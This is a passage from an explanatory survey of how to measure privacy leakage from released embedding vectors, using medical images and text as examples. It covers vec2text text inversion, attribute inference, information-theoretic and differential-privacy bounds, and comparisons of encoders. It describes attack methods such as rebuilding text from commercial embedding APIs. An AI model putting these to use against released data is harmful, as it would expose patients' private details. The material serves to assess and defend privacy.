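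A hospital could add a small mark to a random half of its test radiographs before encoding them, then check whether the mark appears in the right reconstructions. If it doesn't, the decoder has failed to recover that specific detail. Another decoder might succeed, and ruling that out would require a mathematical bound on all decoders.

### Rebuilding text

For short texts, an attacker can sometimes recover the record word for word. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, attacked vectors from two commercial services, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and from an older open model, GTR-base. They used an existing method called vec2text, which trains two language models:

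1. The inverter receives a vector and writes a first guess at the text.
2. The attacker runs the guess through the embedding service to get its vector.
3. The corrector receives the guess, its vector, the target vector and the difference between the two, and writes a better guess.
4. The attacker repeats the correction up to five times, and stops early if the guess's vector is no longer getting closer to the target.

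The attacker only needs to be able to send text to the embedding model, without access to its internals. Elaasar and Lopes trained both models on about 8.8 million short passages from the web. Training for the OpenAI vectors took about 62 hours on five graphics processors.

They report four scores, from the strictest to the most lenient:

- Exact match is the share of texts that the attack reproduces completely, ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces.
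- BLEU counts how many of the rebuilt text's runs of one to four words also occur in the original, with a penalty for texts that are too short.
- ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and compares its length with the length of each text.
- BERTScore computes a vector for every word in its context and matches each word with the most similar one in the other text, so a synonym earns credit.

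BLEU and ROUGE-L can mislead in the same two ways as the image scores. Take the invented query "what are the side effects of lithium for a patient aged 34" and two attempts to rebuild it:

| Rebuilt text | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Drug and age recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| what are the side effects of insulin for a patient aged 43 | 0.63 | 0.83 | Neither |
| lithium 34 | 0 | 0.29 | Both |

Elaasar and Lopes tested 800 texts of each of five kinds, all between 60 and 80 characters long. These are the results for the OpenAI vectors, with every score on a scale from 0 to 100:

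| Score | Health-related questions and instructions | General instructions | Paraphrases of the general instructions | Wikipedia passages | Computer code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 47.4 | 24.5 | 19.8 | 14.4 | 9.8 |
| BLEU | 63.3 | 41.3 | 25.2 | 33.3 | 16.3 |
| ROUGE-L | 86.1 | 72.2 | 57.9 | 54.4 | 34.4 |
| BERTScore | 97.9 | 95.1 | 91.5 | 90.7 | 67.7 |

On the health texts, exact match was 31.6% for Mistral's vectors and 14.8% for GTR-base's. The texts are prompts containing words such as "disease" or "patient" from a public collection, not medical records. Many may follow stock patterns like "What are the symptoms of", which would make them easier to reconstruct.

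Even without a baseline, the 47.4% exact-match rate is strong evidence that the vectors expose their texts, because hardly anyone could guess a whole 60-character sentence without the vector. BERTScore needs a baseline. It was above 87 for every kind of prose and all three embedding models, even for GTR-base's Wikipedia passages, only 9% of which the attack reproduced exactly. Elaasar and Lopes acknowledge that they did not run the attack with shuffled vectors or with none, so it is unknown how much of these scores comes from the decoder's knowledge of ordinary English.

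The results are also a lower bound on what an attacker could recover. The original vec2text study reported recovering 92% of texts of 32 tokens (words or parts of words) exactly in its best setting, but it used different texts and a different search procedure.

### Counting the sensitive words

Exact match treats a sentence as safe if a single word is wrong, even when the diagnosis is right. Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, instead mark the sensitive words in each original text and calculate

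leakage = sensitive words that reappear in the rebuilt texts / all sensitive words in the originals.

They ran vec2text on vectors of clinical notes and counted four kinds of word separately. They also tested two protections. One adds equally strong noise to every number in a vector, and their own method, SPARSE, adds more noise to the numbers that respond most to the sensitive words. The leakage in per cent was:

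| Kind of word | Unprotected | Equal noise | SPARSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 58.5 | 31.9 | 29.0 |
| Sex | 88.4 | 43.4 | 28.5 |
| Disease | 70.4 | 23.3 | 18.3 |
| Symptom | 82.8 | 38.2 | 29.4 |

SPARSE removed about three quarters of the disease leakage but only half of the age leakage, a difference that an average over the four would hide.

This measure does not penalize false alarms. A decoder that wrote "diabetes" in every note would get credit for every patient with diabetes, and one that wrote both "male" and "female" would score 100% on sex. The tester should also count how often a sensitive word appears in rebuilt texts whose originals do not contain it. Running the decoder on shuffled vectors would show how much leakage the measure reports when the decoder lacks the right vector.

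The attack that rebuilds text best can recover fewer sensitive words than a simpler one. On a public collection of sentences, Tsai and colleagues compared vec2text with the kind of attack that Song and Raghunathan used, a small network that predicts which words a text contains but not their order. On unprotected vectors, vec2text recovered 60.1% of the sensitive words and the small network 53.2%. With the strongest SPARSE noise, vec2text recovered 4.3% and the small network 17.6%. A tester who used only vec2text because it did better on unprotected vectors would have found about a quarter as many sensitive words under that noise as the small network did.

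### Tables, and the trouble with averages

For tables, the tester scores each column according to its data type. For a column of categories, such as occupation, the score is the share of values that the attacker gets wrong. For a column of numbers, it can be the average error in the column's units, such as years for age, or the share of guesses that fall within a set distance of the true value.

The 2023 paper by Staab and colleagues shows how the baseline affects a reconstruction score. They replaced detailed values in US census records with broad groups, such as a single group for ages 20 to 63. Across the 16 attributes, the number of possible values fell from 196 to 34, while a classifier that predicts employment lost only one percentage point of accuracy. An attacker then tried to restore the original values and got 23% of them wrong.

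The leak is smaller than the attacker's 77% accuracy suggests. Always guessing the most common value in each column is right 72.5% of the time, so the attacker eliminated only 16% of that baseline's errors. For sex, the attacker was wrong 48% of the time, close to a coin toss. The average error is much lower, so other columns must be far easier to guess. These are presumably columns where nearly everyone has the same value.

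Columns that are hard to guess can also dominate an average. In another set of census records, the occupation column has 477 possible values. Staab and colleagues found that a few columns of this kind dominated the average when they grouped the data more coarsely. Someone who wanted to protect place of birth would have to look at that column's own curve.

Dividing each column's error by its baseline puts the columns on a common scale, but it does not make them equally important. Suppose that, in a table with ten columns, one attacker recovers everybody's HIV status and nothing else, while another recovers a tenth of the variation in every column. The average share recovered is 10% for both. This is another reason to report each attribute separately, as the review of data minimisation by Staab and colleagues recommends.

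Ranking guesses by confidence also matters for a single column. In the 2023 paper, the error fell considerably when Staab and colleagues counted only the attacker's most confident guesses.

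## Can a bound cover every attacker and every attribute?

A trained attacker's score is only a lower bound on leakage, because a better attacker may find more. Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, point out that researchers have already broken several encoders that had withstood every known attack. In *PEOPL*, Esfahanizadeh, Yala and colleagues (2023) encode chest radiographs with a randomly chosen neural network, which the hospital keeps secret, and publish the vectors with the diagnoses. Their scheme withstood their attacks better than linear schemes did, but they write that these tests do not guarantee privacy against all attackers, and they advise against using the scheme for sensitive data yet.

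An upper bound limits every attacker, including ones that nobody has built. It therefore has to hold for the Bayes-optimal attacker, which has the lowest possible average loss. *On the Measurement of Privacy as an Attacker's Estimation Error* (Rebollo-Monedero, Parra-Arnau and colleagues, 2011) proposes measuring privacy by that loss and lets the tester choose the loss function. Since nobody can build the optimal attacker, a bound has to come from a calculation about the release, and it holds only if the calculation's assumptions do.

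### Information about one attribute

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If half of the patients have a yes-or-no attribute, its entropy is 1 bit. The mutual information between the release and the attribute is the average amount of that uncertainty that a vector removes. Fano's inequality converts it into a limit on accuracy. For a yes-or-no attribute *Z* and a release *E*,

h(error rate) ≥ H(*Z*) − I(*Z*; *E*),

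where H(*Z*) is the entropy of the attribute, I(*Z*; *E*) is the mutual information, and h(*p*) = −*p* log2 *p* − (1 − *p*) log2(1 − *p*).

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the attribute that remains after the attacker has seen the vector. The attacker's guess, together with whether it is wrong, determines the attribute. The remaining uncertainty therefore cannot exceed the uncertainty about whether the guess is wrong, which is at most h(error rate).

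If a vector removes 0.1 bits of uncertainty about an attribute that half of the patients have, then h(error rate) must be at least 0.9. That requires an error rate of at least 31.6%, so no attacker can be right more than 68.4% of the time, which is 18 points better than guessing. For a rarer attribute, 0.1 bits is a larger share of the total uncertainty. Only 7.4% of the Dunedin images show a tube, so the entropy is 0.38 bits, and removing 0.1 bits raises the limit on accuracy from 92.6% to 95.1%.

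Fano's inequality limits average accuracy, so it can miss a small exposed group. Two releases can each carry 0.1 bits about a balanced attribute. One contains every patient's attribute, with a random 31.6% of the values wrong, which leaves the attacker unsure about everybody. The other reveals the attribute of one patient in ten and nothing about the rest. On the second release, the best attacker is right only 55% of the time overall but is certain about a tenth of the patients.

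### When a neural network estimates the information

The hospital cannot use Fano's inequality without knowing the mutual information, and nobody can calculate that exactly for vectors of 768 numbers with an unknown distribution. Many researchers estimate it with a neural network. Noorbakhsh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Inf2Guard*, train encoders to keep such an estimate low for private facts. Their estimator has three steps:

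1. Train a network *q* to predict the private fact from the vector.
2. Average log *q*, the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the fact, over real pairs of vectors and facts.
3. Subtract the same average over mismatched pairs, in which each vector comes with a random patient's fact.

The result is an upper bound on the mutual information only if the network's predictions lie closer to the real pairing of vectors and facts than to a random one. A network that has learned nothing does not meet this condition. If it predicts 50% for every patient, the two averages are equal and the estimate is zero, no matter how much the vectors reveal.

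Checking the condition requires the true probability of the fact for each vector, and anyone who knew those probabilities would already be the Bayes-optimal attacker. Noorbakhsh and colleagues cite a proof that a sufficiently flexible network, trained well enough, almost surely meets the condition, but a tester can't confirm that a particular network does. They also train their encoder against a classifier that tries to infer the private fact. Elazar and Goldberg used the same kind of training, and their adversary seemed to fail, but a newly trained classifier recovered the author's race. A low estimate from a neural network should therefore be treated as one more attacker's score.

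### Estimating the best attacker from near neighbours

Another estimate uses the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each vector the label of the most similar vector in the attacker's data. With unlimited data, that neighbour is practically identical to the vector, so the two patients have the same chance of having the attribute. If the optimal attacker would err at this point with probability *r*, the two patients' labels differ with probability 2*r*(1 − *r*). Averaging over all vectors gives

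nearest-neighbour error ≤ 2*R*(1 − *R*),

where *R* is the optimal attacker's error rate. Solving for *R* turns a measured error into a limit:

*R* ≥ (1 − √(1 − 2 × nearest-neighbour error)) / 2.

If the nearest-neighbour rule is wrong for 32% of patients, the square root is 0.6 and *R* is at least 20%. The best possible attacker is then right for between 68% and 80% of patients, since the rule itself is right for 68%.

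The upper figure is reliable only with unlimited data. In 768 dimensions, the nearest of some 15,000 radiographs may be far away, and it may match the patient's in body size or camera angle rather than in the presence of a tube. The measured error is then too high, which makes the limit on the attacker's accuracy too low. At the extreme, if the neighbour's label is unrelated to the patient's, the measured error for a balanced attribute is 50%, and the formula wrongly implies that no attacker can do better than chance.

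### Limits from deliberate noise

A hospital can avoid estimating anything if it randomises the vectors in a way that it can analyse exactly. Under local differential privacy, it randomises each vector before publication so that, for any two radiographs *x* and *x*′ and any output *e*,

P(*e* | *x*) ≤ e^*ε* × P(*e* | *x*′).

No output is more than e^*ε* times as probable for one radiograph as for another, so seeing an output multiplies the odds of any fact about the radiograph by at most e^*ε*. A smaller *ε* therefore means stronger protection.

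With an *ε* of 1, that factor is 2.72. If half of the patients have an attribute, its odds start at 1 to 1 and can rise to at most 2.72 to 1, a probability of 73.1%. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) gives the general limit on accuracy as (e^*ε* + *δ*) / (e^*ε* + 1), where *δ* is a small allowance for cases in which the guarantee fails. With an *ε* of 10 and a *δ* of 0, the limit is above 99.99%.

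If *δ* is zero, the limit holds for every patient and every output, whatever the attacker knows or can compute. The average therefore cannot look safe while a tenth of the patients are fully exposed. Before seeing the vector, an attacker gives a Dunedin patient a 7.4% chance of having a tube. With an *ε* of 1, seeing the vector can raise that chance to at most 17.8%. If the attacker already knows that the patient has a pneumothorax, the chance starts at 39.2% and can rise to at most 63.7%.

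The noise limits the authorised task in the same way. With an *ε* of 1, no pneumothorax detector can reach an AUROC above 0.731, while a linear detector scored 0.907 on He and colleagues' unprotected vectors. Hwang and colleagues cite a proof that an encoding cannot both make records strongly indistinguishable and stay useful. The protection also weakens with each release. If the hospital publishes three vectors of one patient and randomises each separately with an *ε* of 1, the factors multiply to about 20, and the 73.1% bound rises to 95.3%.

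### A limit for every possible secret

Fano's inequality and the nearest-neighbour estimate need a named attribute, but a hospital may not know what an attacker is looking for. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, define a measure that covers every possible target. Let *U* be any fact with a limited number of possible values that depends on the record, even if only by chance. The maximal leakage is the largest value, over all such facts, of

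log2( chance of guessing *U* from the release / chance of guessing *U* without it ).

Nobody could try every fact, but Issa and colleagues prove that the maximum has a simple formula when records and outputs have a finite number of possible values:

maximal leakage = log2 of the sum, over all outputs *e*, of the largest P(*e* | *x*) for any record *x*.

The argument goes one output at a time:

1. The chance that output *e* appears and *U* has the value *u* is a sum over records. Each term is the probability of the record, times the probability that it has the value *u*, times P(*e* | *x*).
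2. Replacing every P(*e* | *x*) with the largest one can only increase the sum. The result is that largest value times the overall probability of *u*.
3. The probability of *u* is at most the chance of guessing *U* without the release. Adding up over all outputs therefore gives a success rate of at most the blind one times the sum in the formula.

Some fact always reaches this limit. Issa and colleagues construct one by splitting every record into equally likely pieces and having the attacker guess which piece it is.

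Suppose the hospital publishes one bit per radiograph. The largest probability of each of the two possible outputs is at most 1, so the sum is at most 2 and the maximal leakage is at most one bit. The release can therefore at most double an attacker's chance of guessing anything, such as raising the chance of naming a patient's record number from one in a million to two in a million. If the hospital flips the bit at random a quarter of the time, the sum falls to 1.5.

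A bound that allows an attacker's chance of guessing correctly to double does not protect easily guessed facts. If half of the patients have an attribute, that chance can rise from 50% to 100%, and the published bit might be the attribute itself.

Maximal leakage detects exposure that other measures miss. Issa and colleagues compare two ways of publishing random records, here with 64 bits each. The first publishes a record in full if it is divisible by eight and publishes the number 1 otherwise. The second publishes the first nine bits of every record.

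| | Publishes one record in eight in full | Publishes nine bits of every record |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 8.2 bits | 9 bits |
| Chance of guessing a whole record | At least 1 in 8 | 1 in 2^55 |
| Maximal leakage | 61 bits | 9 bits |

By mutual information, the release that fully exposes an eighth of the people is slightly safer. Reconstruction error can mislead in a similar way. Suppose the hospital tosses a coin and publishes a string of random bits either unchanged or with every bit flipped. An attacker who tries to get as many bits right as possible will get half of them wrong on average, no better than guessing blindly. But only two strings are possible, so the attacker can find the right one in at most two tries. For a string of *n* bits, the maximal leakage is *n* − 1 bits.

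Maximal leakage is hard to use on ordinary vectors. If an encoder adds no noise, its maximal leakage is the logarithm of the number of different vectors it can produce, and that number is enormous for radiographs. Estimating the leakage from samples takes more data when the rarest record is rarer, so the hospital would have to add noise itself and calculate the leakage from that noise.

### Why a useful release must leak something

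Maximal leakage also includes information the hospital wants to reveal. Stadler and colleagues therefore asked whether a release could leak almost nothing beyond the task label, whatever the attacker was looking for. Their least-privilege principle limits conditional leakage to *γ* for every attribute at once. An attacker who sees the vector and the label can be at most 2^*γ* times as likely to guess any attribute correctly as one who sees only the label. The limit excludes fundamental leakage, which is what the label reveals by itself.

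They prove that a release cannot satisfy this for a given *γ* if its usefulness for the task is greater than *γ*. They measure usefulness as the gain, in bits, from predicting the label with the vector rather than always naming the most common label. Suppose half of the patients have the condition and a detector using the vectors is right 90% of the time. The detector is 1.8 times as accurate as blind guessing, a gain of log₂ 1.8 ≈ 0.85 bits, so *γ* must be at least 0.85. Some attribute must then be at least about 1.8 times as easy to guess with the vector, even for someone who already has the label.

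The theorem assumes that every record could have received any label, which Stadler and colleagues consider realistic when labels are subjective or contain errors. Maximal leakage depends on which records are possible, not on how probable each one is. Under this assumption, knowing the label doesn't rule out any record, so maximal leakage is as high for someone who knows the label as for someone who doesn't. It is also at least as large as the gain on the task, because the label is one of the facts that the vector helps to guess.

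The theorem does not apply if the record determines the label with certainty. The hospital could then publish only the label, which would be perfectly useful and leak nothing further. But one label error in a billion is enough to make the theorem apply again. It then guarantees that some attribute leaks, though that attribute may not interest anybody. The gain is a ratio, so the leaked attribute could be one that an attacker guesses correctly once in a million tries from the label and 1.8 times in a million with the vector.

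The experiments are more worrying than the theorem because they involve attributes that people recognise. Stadler and colleagues used 13,143 face photographs with 12 labels such as "smiling" and "oval face". They trained a network on one label at a time, gave an attacker a fifth of the photographs, and measured how much the network's vectors helped the attacker guess the other labels, compared with knowing the task label alone. For every task, at least one attribute had a larger gain than the task itself. Vectors from a network trained to detect smiling, for example, helped the attacker guess whether the person was white.

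They then retrained each network to hide the attribute that had leaked most. Leakage of that attribute fell, but another attribute still leaked more than the task gained, an effect they call "whack-a-mole". Their attacker was a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, so the true leakage may be larger than they measured.

Neither the theorem nor the experiments rule out hiding one named attribute, and Stadler and colleagues say this is sometimes possible. The theorem does not show which attribute will leak, so a hospital that only needs to hide chest tubes has to look at how tubes and pneumothorax are related, as He and colleagues did.

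Stadler and colleagues also prove that local differential privacy with a given *ε*, expressed in bits, implies the least-privilege principle with *γ* equal to *ε*. They conclude that the principle cannot be an alternative to differential privacy that loses less usefulness. The proof doesn't establish this, because it only shows that the same upper limit on usefulness applies to both. A noise-free release of one bit satisfies the principle with a *γ* of 1 but does not satisfy local differential privacy for any *ε*, unless the bit is the same for everyone. When *γ* and *ε* are set to the same value, the least-privilege principle can therefore permit a more useful release.

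### Bounds on rebuilding the record

A reconstruction attack estimates numbers instead of guessing from a short list, so it needs a bound on error. Suppose the hospital adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation *σ* to every number in a vector. If a pixel *x* appears in the vector as *a* × *x* plus noise, an attacker who divides by *a* estimates the pixel with an average squared error of *σ*² / *a*². The reciprocal, *a*² / *σ*², is the Fisher information about the pixel, which measures how precisely the pixel can be estimated from the release.

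Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, apply the same idea to whole records with *d* numbers:

1. Let *J* be the table of how much each number in the vector changes when each number in the record changes slightly. The information matrix is *I* = *J*ᵀ*J* / *σ*².
2. A theorem called the Cramér-Rao bound limits attacks that are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero over the noise for every possible record. The average squared error of such an attack is at least Tr(*I*⁻¹) / *d*, where the trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.
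3. An average of reciprocals is never smaller than the reciprocal of the average. The mean squared error is therefore at least *d* / Tr(*I*).

If every pixel appears in the vector unchanged except for noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the information about each pixel is 4 and the bound is 0.25. Suppose pixel values follow a bell curve around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. An attacker who ignores the vector and answers 0.5 for every pixel has a mean squared error of 0.04, far below the bound. The bound doesn't apply to this attacker because the answer is biased, meaning it is systematically wrong for any pixel that isn't 0.5. Decoders trained on other people's radiographs are also biased, towards what chests usually look like.

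Maeng and colleagues extend the bound to all attackers with another theorem, the van Trees inequality, which adds what the attacker knew beforehand:

mean squared error ≥ 1 / (release information per number + prior information per number).

For the pixels in the example, the prior information is 1 / 0.2² = 25. The bound is 1 / (4 + 25), or about 0.034, and the best possible attack achieves it.

The formula averages the information over all pixels, which makes it weak if the encoder keeps some and discards others. Hwang and colleagues replace it with

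mean squared error ≥ Tr( (*I* + *S*)⁻¹ ) / *d*,

where *I* is now the average information matrix over all records and *S* is the matrix of prior information. Suppose an encoder keeps half of the pixels almost exactly, with a noise level of 0.001, and drops the others. The table compares this encoder with the one that adds noise of 0.5 to every pixel:

| | Every pixel, noise 0.5 | Half of the pixels, noise 0.001 |
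|---|---|---|
| Unbiased attackers only, *d* / Tr(*I*) | 0.25 | 0.000002 |
| Any attacker, Maeng and colleagues | 0.034 | 0.000002 |
| Any attacker, Hwang and colleagues | 0.034 | 0.02 |
| Best possible attack | 0.034 | 0.02 |

Hwang and colleagues also have a version for encoders that add no noise. It gives 0.02 for the second encoder even if its noise is zero, in which case the older bound falls to zero.

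For real images, the prior information is unknown and has to be estimated with a model trained on examples. In one of Maeng and colleagues' tests on small photographs, an attack did better than their estimated bound allowed, probably because the estimate of the prior was wrong. Hwang and colleagues used a better model, and no attack broke their bounds in tests on handwritten digits and small photographs. But for noise-free encoders, they treat a direction as discarded if the encoder's response to it is less than a hundredth of its strongest response. An attacker with precise enough vectors might still recover something from those directions, so the guarantee is approximate. Both bounds also require adding a little noise to the original images, and they apply to the error in rebuilding those noisy versions.

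Even an exact bound on reconstruction error doesn't protect a particular fact. In the example with half the pixels, the bound of 0.02 is correct, but the tube may lie in the half the attacker can see. Hwang and colleagues partly address this by bounding perceptual distances such as LPIPS. Those bounds also held, but they were loose and hardly changed as the encoder discarded more information.

Maeng and colleagues' results show that a release can resist reconstruction and still be informative. They added enough noise to keep the attacker's reconstruction error fairly high, but a network given the noisy vectors still sorted photographs into ten kinds of object with 91.35% accuracy, compared with 92.70% without protection. An attacker could infer a sensitive attribute just as well if the vectors recorded it as clearly.

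### One formula for guessing and rebuilding

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, let the tester define what counts as a successful reconstruction. The attacker knows every record except one, and the probability of each possible value of the missing record. A release is reconstruction robust with parameters *η* and *γ* if no attack can get an error of *η* or less with a probability above *γ*. (This *γ* is a probability, unlike the one in the least-privilege principle.) The tester could measure error as the squared difference between images, or as 0 for a correct guess about the tube and 1 for a wrong one, which makes attribute inference a special case.

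If the release satisfies differential privacy with parameter *ε*, then

*γ* = e^*ε* × *κ*,

where *κ* is the success rate of the best attack that ignores the release. Suppose a blind guess comes close enough to a patient's radiograph once in 10,000 tries. With an *ε* of 1, the best attack succeeds at most 2.7 times in 10,000, and with an *ε* of 5, at most 1.5% of the time. The same *ε* of 5 gives no useful protection for a yes-or-no attribute, where a blind guess is already right half of the time.

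Balle and colleagues found the same pattern when they attacked models trained on handwritten digits. Values of *ε* much too large to prevent membership inference still stopped their reconstruction attack and barely reduced the models' accuracy. But this protection relies on the attacker's uncertainty about the record. They also prove that if a release strongly resists exact reconstruction by every attacker who has narrowed the record down to two candidates, it must satisfy differential privacy, with parameters that depend on how strong the resistance is.

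Kulynych and colleagues replace the formula with a tighter one that covers re-identification, attribute inference and reconstruction together:

success ≤ 1 − f(baseline).

Here f is the trade-off curve of the release. For each false-positive rate, f gives the lowest share of members that any membership test must miss. The baseline is the success rate without the release, so the limit on a membership test becomes a limit on every other attack. With an *ε* of 1 and a *δ* of zero, the two formulas give:

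| Success without the release | Limit from Balle and colleagues | Limit from Kulynych and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.027% | 0.027% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 27.2% |
| 50% | None | 81.6% |
| 92.6% | None | 97.3% |

The general formula is still looser than a calculation for a particular attribute. For a balanced yes-or-no attribute, the odds calculation gave 73.1%. For tubes, the same calculation showed that no patient's chance of having one can exceed 17.8%, so "no tube" remains the best guess for every patient and accuracy cannot exceed 92.6%. Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be tightened for yes-or-no attributes.

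It helps most when the tester calculates f from the actual noise instead of from *ε* and *δ* alone. The US Census Bureau protected its 2020 state-level tables with an *ε* of 10.6 and a tiny *δ*. By the standard calculation, publishing the tables could raise an attack's success rate by more than 99 percentage points. An earlier refinement reduces that limit to 73 points, and Kulynych and colleagues reduce it to 52. Tighter limits also allow less noise for the same guaranteed level of risk, which raised accuracy from 52% to 70% in their test on classifying the mood of short texts.

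The 52-point limit applies to the worst possible baseline. For a specific baseline the limit is often much lower, which gives the data holder an incentive to pick one that makes the release look safer. For a private fact such as a patient's HIV status, Kulynych and colleagues distinguish an attacker who targets nobody in particular and knows only how common HIV is from one who has looked up a patient's background. The limit can be quite different for these two attackers. Kulynych and colleagues warn that setting the baseline too low understates the risk, and they recommend the worst-case limit for high-risk releases, such as a model that anyone can download.

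## Do different measures of the same release agree?

Three papers from 2026 applied several measures to the same vectors, and the measures often disagreed. A release that scores well on one or two tests therefore may not score well on the others. This matters for the many organisations that publish vectors without adding noise. The bounds that cover every attack require deliberate noise, so these organisations have to test separately for matching, attribute inference and other attacks.

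### Matching scans and guessing sex

Bajar and colleagues ran a matching test and an attribute test on the same brain-scan vectors. Three of their five encoders, AnatCL, 3D-Neuro-SimCLR and Brain-MRI-SSL, were trained on brain scans. DINO-ViT was trained on ordinary photographs, and SAM-Med3D was trained to outline organs in many kinds of medical scan. The test scans came from two collections that follow people over time. OASIS-2 has 150 people, with at least a year between scans. MIRIAD has 69 people, with up to 12 scans each over two weeks to two years.

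The attacker in the matching test runs other scans through the same public encoder and looks for the closest one. The similarity of two vectors *z* and *z*′ is

1 / (1 + Σ |*z*ₖ − *z*′ₖ| / (|*z*ₖ| + |*z*′ₖ|)).

Each position *k* adds between 0 and 1 to the sum, so positions with large values don't dominate. The test takes each scan in turn, ranks all the others by similarity to it, and counts a success if the top-ranked scan shows the same person. It leaves out 185 MIRIAD scans that repeated another scan from the same session. This matters because critics had attributed the matches in earlier work on eye and chest images to near-identical pictures.

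They also computed a linkability score, which a hospital can calculate before publishing if it knows which scans belong together. It compares the similarity scores *t* of same-person pairs with those of different-person pairs:

*D* = ∫ p(*t* | same) × max(0, P(same | *t*) − P(different | *t*)) d*t*

A pair counts only if its similarity makes "same person" more probable than "different people", and it counts for more when the evidence is stronger. In this invented example, the two kinds of pair are equally common:

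| Similarity | Share of same-person pairs | Share of different-person pairs | Probability of "same" | Contribution to *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0% | 100% | 0.60 × 1 = 0.60 |
| Medium | 30% | 10% | 75% | 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 |
| Low | 10% | 90% | 10% | 0 |

*D* is 0.75. If only one pair in ten showed the same person, a pair with medium similarity would have a 25% chance of being a match, and *D* would fall to 0.60. *D* therefore depends on how common the tester assumes matches to be.

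These are the results for matching and for recorded sex, which a random forest predicted from the vectors of people it had not seen. The sex scores are balanced accuracies:

| Encoder | OASIS-2: linkability | OASIS-2: correct matches | OASIS-2: sex | MIRIAD: linkability | MIRIAD: correct matches | MIRIAD: sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnatCL | 0.93 | 92.1% | 67.7% | 0.97 | 99.4% | 69.5% |
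| DINO-ViT | 0.78 | 82.4% | 78.9% | 0.88 | 97.5% | 87.2% |
| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR | 0.66 | 66.5% | 70.1% | 0.79 | 97.1% | 77.9% |
| Brain-MRI-SSL | 0.56 | 57.6% | 90.9% | 0.85 | 97.3% | 95.5% |
| SAM-Med3D | 0.26 | 13.9% | 86.3% | 0.51 | 77.5% | 88.5% |
| Random guess | – | 0.7% | 50% | – | 1.5% | 50% |

(For SAM-Med3D's matches on MIRIAD, the paper's text gives about 89% instead of the 77.5% in its table. It is the lowest figure either way.)

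On OASIS-2, the two tests rank the encoders almost in reverse. A hospital choosing by the matching test would pick SAM-Med3D, whose vectors reveal sex 86% of the time, while one choosing by the sex test would pick AnatCL, whose vectors are the easiest to match. With only five encoders, two unrelated rankings would be this opposed about one time in 15, so the results do not establish that lowering one risk raises the other. They do show that a low score on one test does not guarantee a low score on the other.

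Image preparation may explain part of the pattern. AnatCL's pipeline warps each brain to a common shape and keeps a map of its grey matter. The warping probably removes much of the difference in brain size, which is a strong clue to sex, while the map preserves fine detail that differs between individuals. SAM-Med3D's pipeline has no brain-specific steps. Bajar and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the encoders also differ in architecture and training data.

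AnatCL's low sex score also gives limited reassurance, because it matters only for patients whose scans the attacker doesn't have. An attacker who matches a vector to a named patient's scan usually knows the patient's sex already. A stronger classifier than a random forest might raise the score.

Even the two measures of matching can disagree. As a comparison, Bajar and colleagues used 15 anatomical measurements from a standard program instead of a learned vector. On OASIS-2, these measurements had a higher linkability score than DINO-ViT's vectors (0.81 against 0.78) but produced fewer correct matches (75.0% against 82.4%). Linkability averages over all pairs of a person's scans, while a correct match needs only one of the person's other scans to be the closest.

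### Encoded demographics and membership risk

Askari and Golnari tested whether individual patients are easier to recognise as part of a classifier's training data when their vectors make their sex, race or age easy to read. They used the 200 classifiers they had trained on chest X-ray vectors. They measured how strongly a vector encodes an attribute by the probability that a linear classifier gave to the patient's true group, adjusted for the group's size. They measured membership risk by the patient's own AUROC across the 200 classifiers.

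They then computed the correlation between the two, after accounting for the number of images, the number of findings, the size of the patient's group and how isolated the patient's vector was. A correlation that is not statistically significant may only mean that there were too few patients. Askari and Golnari therefore treated correlations between −0.1 and 0.1 as negligible and checked whether the whole 95% confidence interval lay in that range. It did in all 72 comparisons on CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, where every correlation was within 0.035 of zero. On a second collection, 22 of 28 comparisons passed. The other six all concerned age, with correlations between −0.145 and −0.088, so patients whose age was easier to read tended to be slightly less exposed.

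Whole encoders, however, rank in the same order on both measures. RAD-DINO's vectors revealed the most about demographics and led to the highest membership risk, followed by DINOv2's and then BiomedCLIP's. Two unrelated measures would put three encoders in the same order by chance one time in six. Askari and Golnari suggest that richer vectors may raise both scores without one causing the other.

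They also tried to erase sex, race and age together with LEACE, then trained the classifiers again. The AUROCs on CheXpert were:

| | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring sex, linear classifier | 0.893 | 0.564 | 0.998 | 0.683 |
| Inferring sex, neural network | 0.914 | 0.794 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| Membership, linear diagnostic classifier | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0.694 | 0.695 |
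| Membership, neural diagnostic classifier | 0.698 | 0.700 | 0.907 | 0.913 |

The RAD-DINO result is weak evidence, because a neural network could still predict sex almost perfectly after the erasure. BiomedCLIP is a better test because a neural network's AUROC also fell, from 0.820 to 0.561 for age and from 0.683 to 0.591 for race, and membership risk still did not change. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with an eraser that also defeats nonlinear attackers.

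The erasure did affect a third measure, fairness. Before erasure, neural classifiers using BiomedCLIP's vectors called sick patients healthy at a rate 16.7 percentage points higher for people under 40 than for the reference age group. Erasure cut the gap to 5.4 points. Despite this improvement, the training patients were not better hidden.

### One noisy code and three attacks

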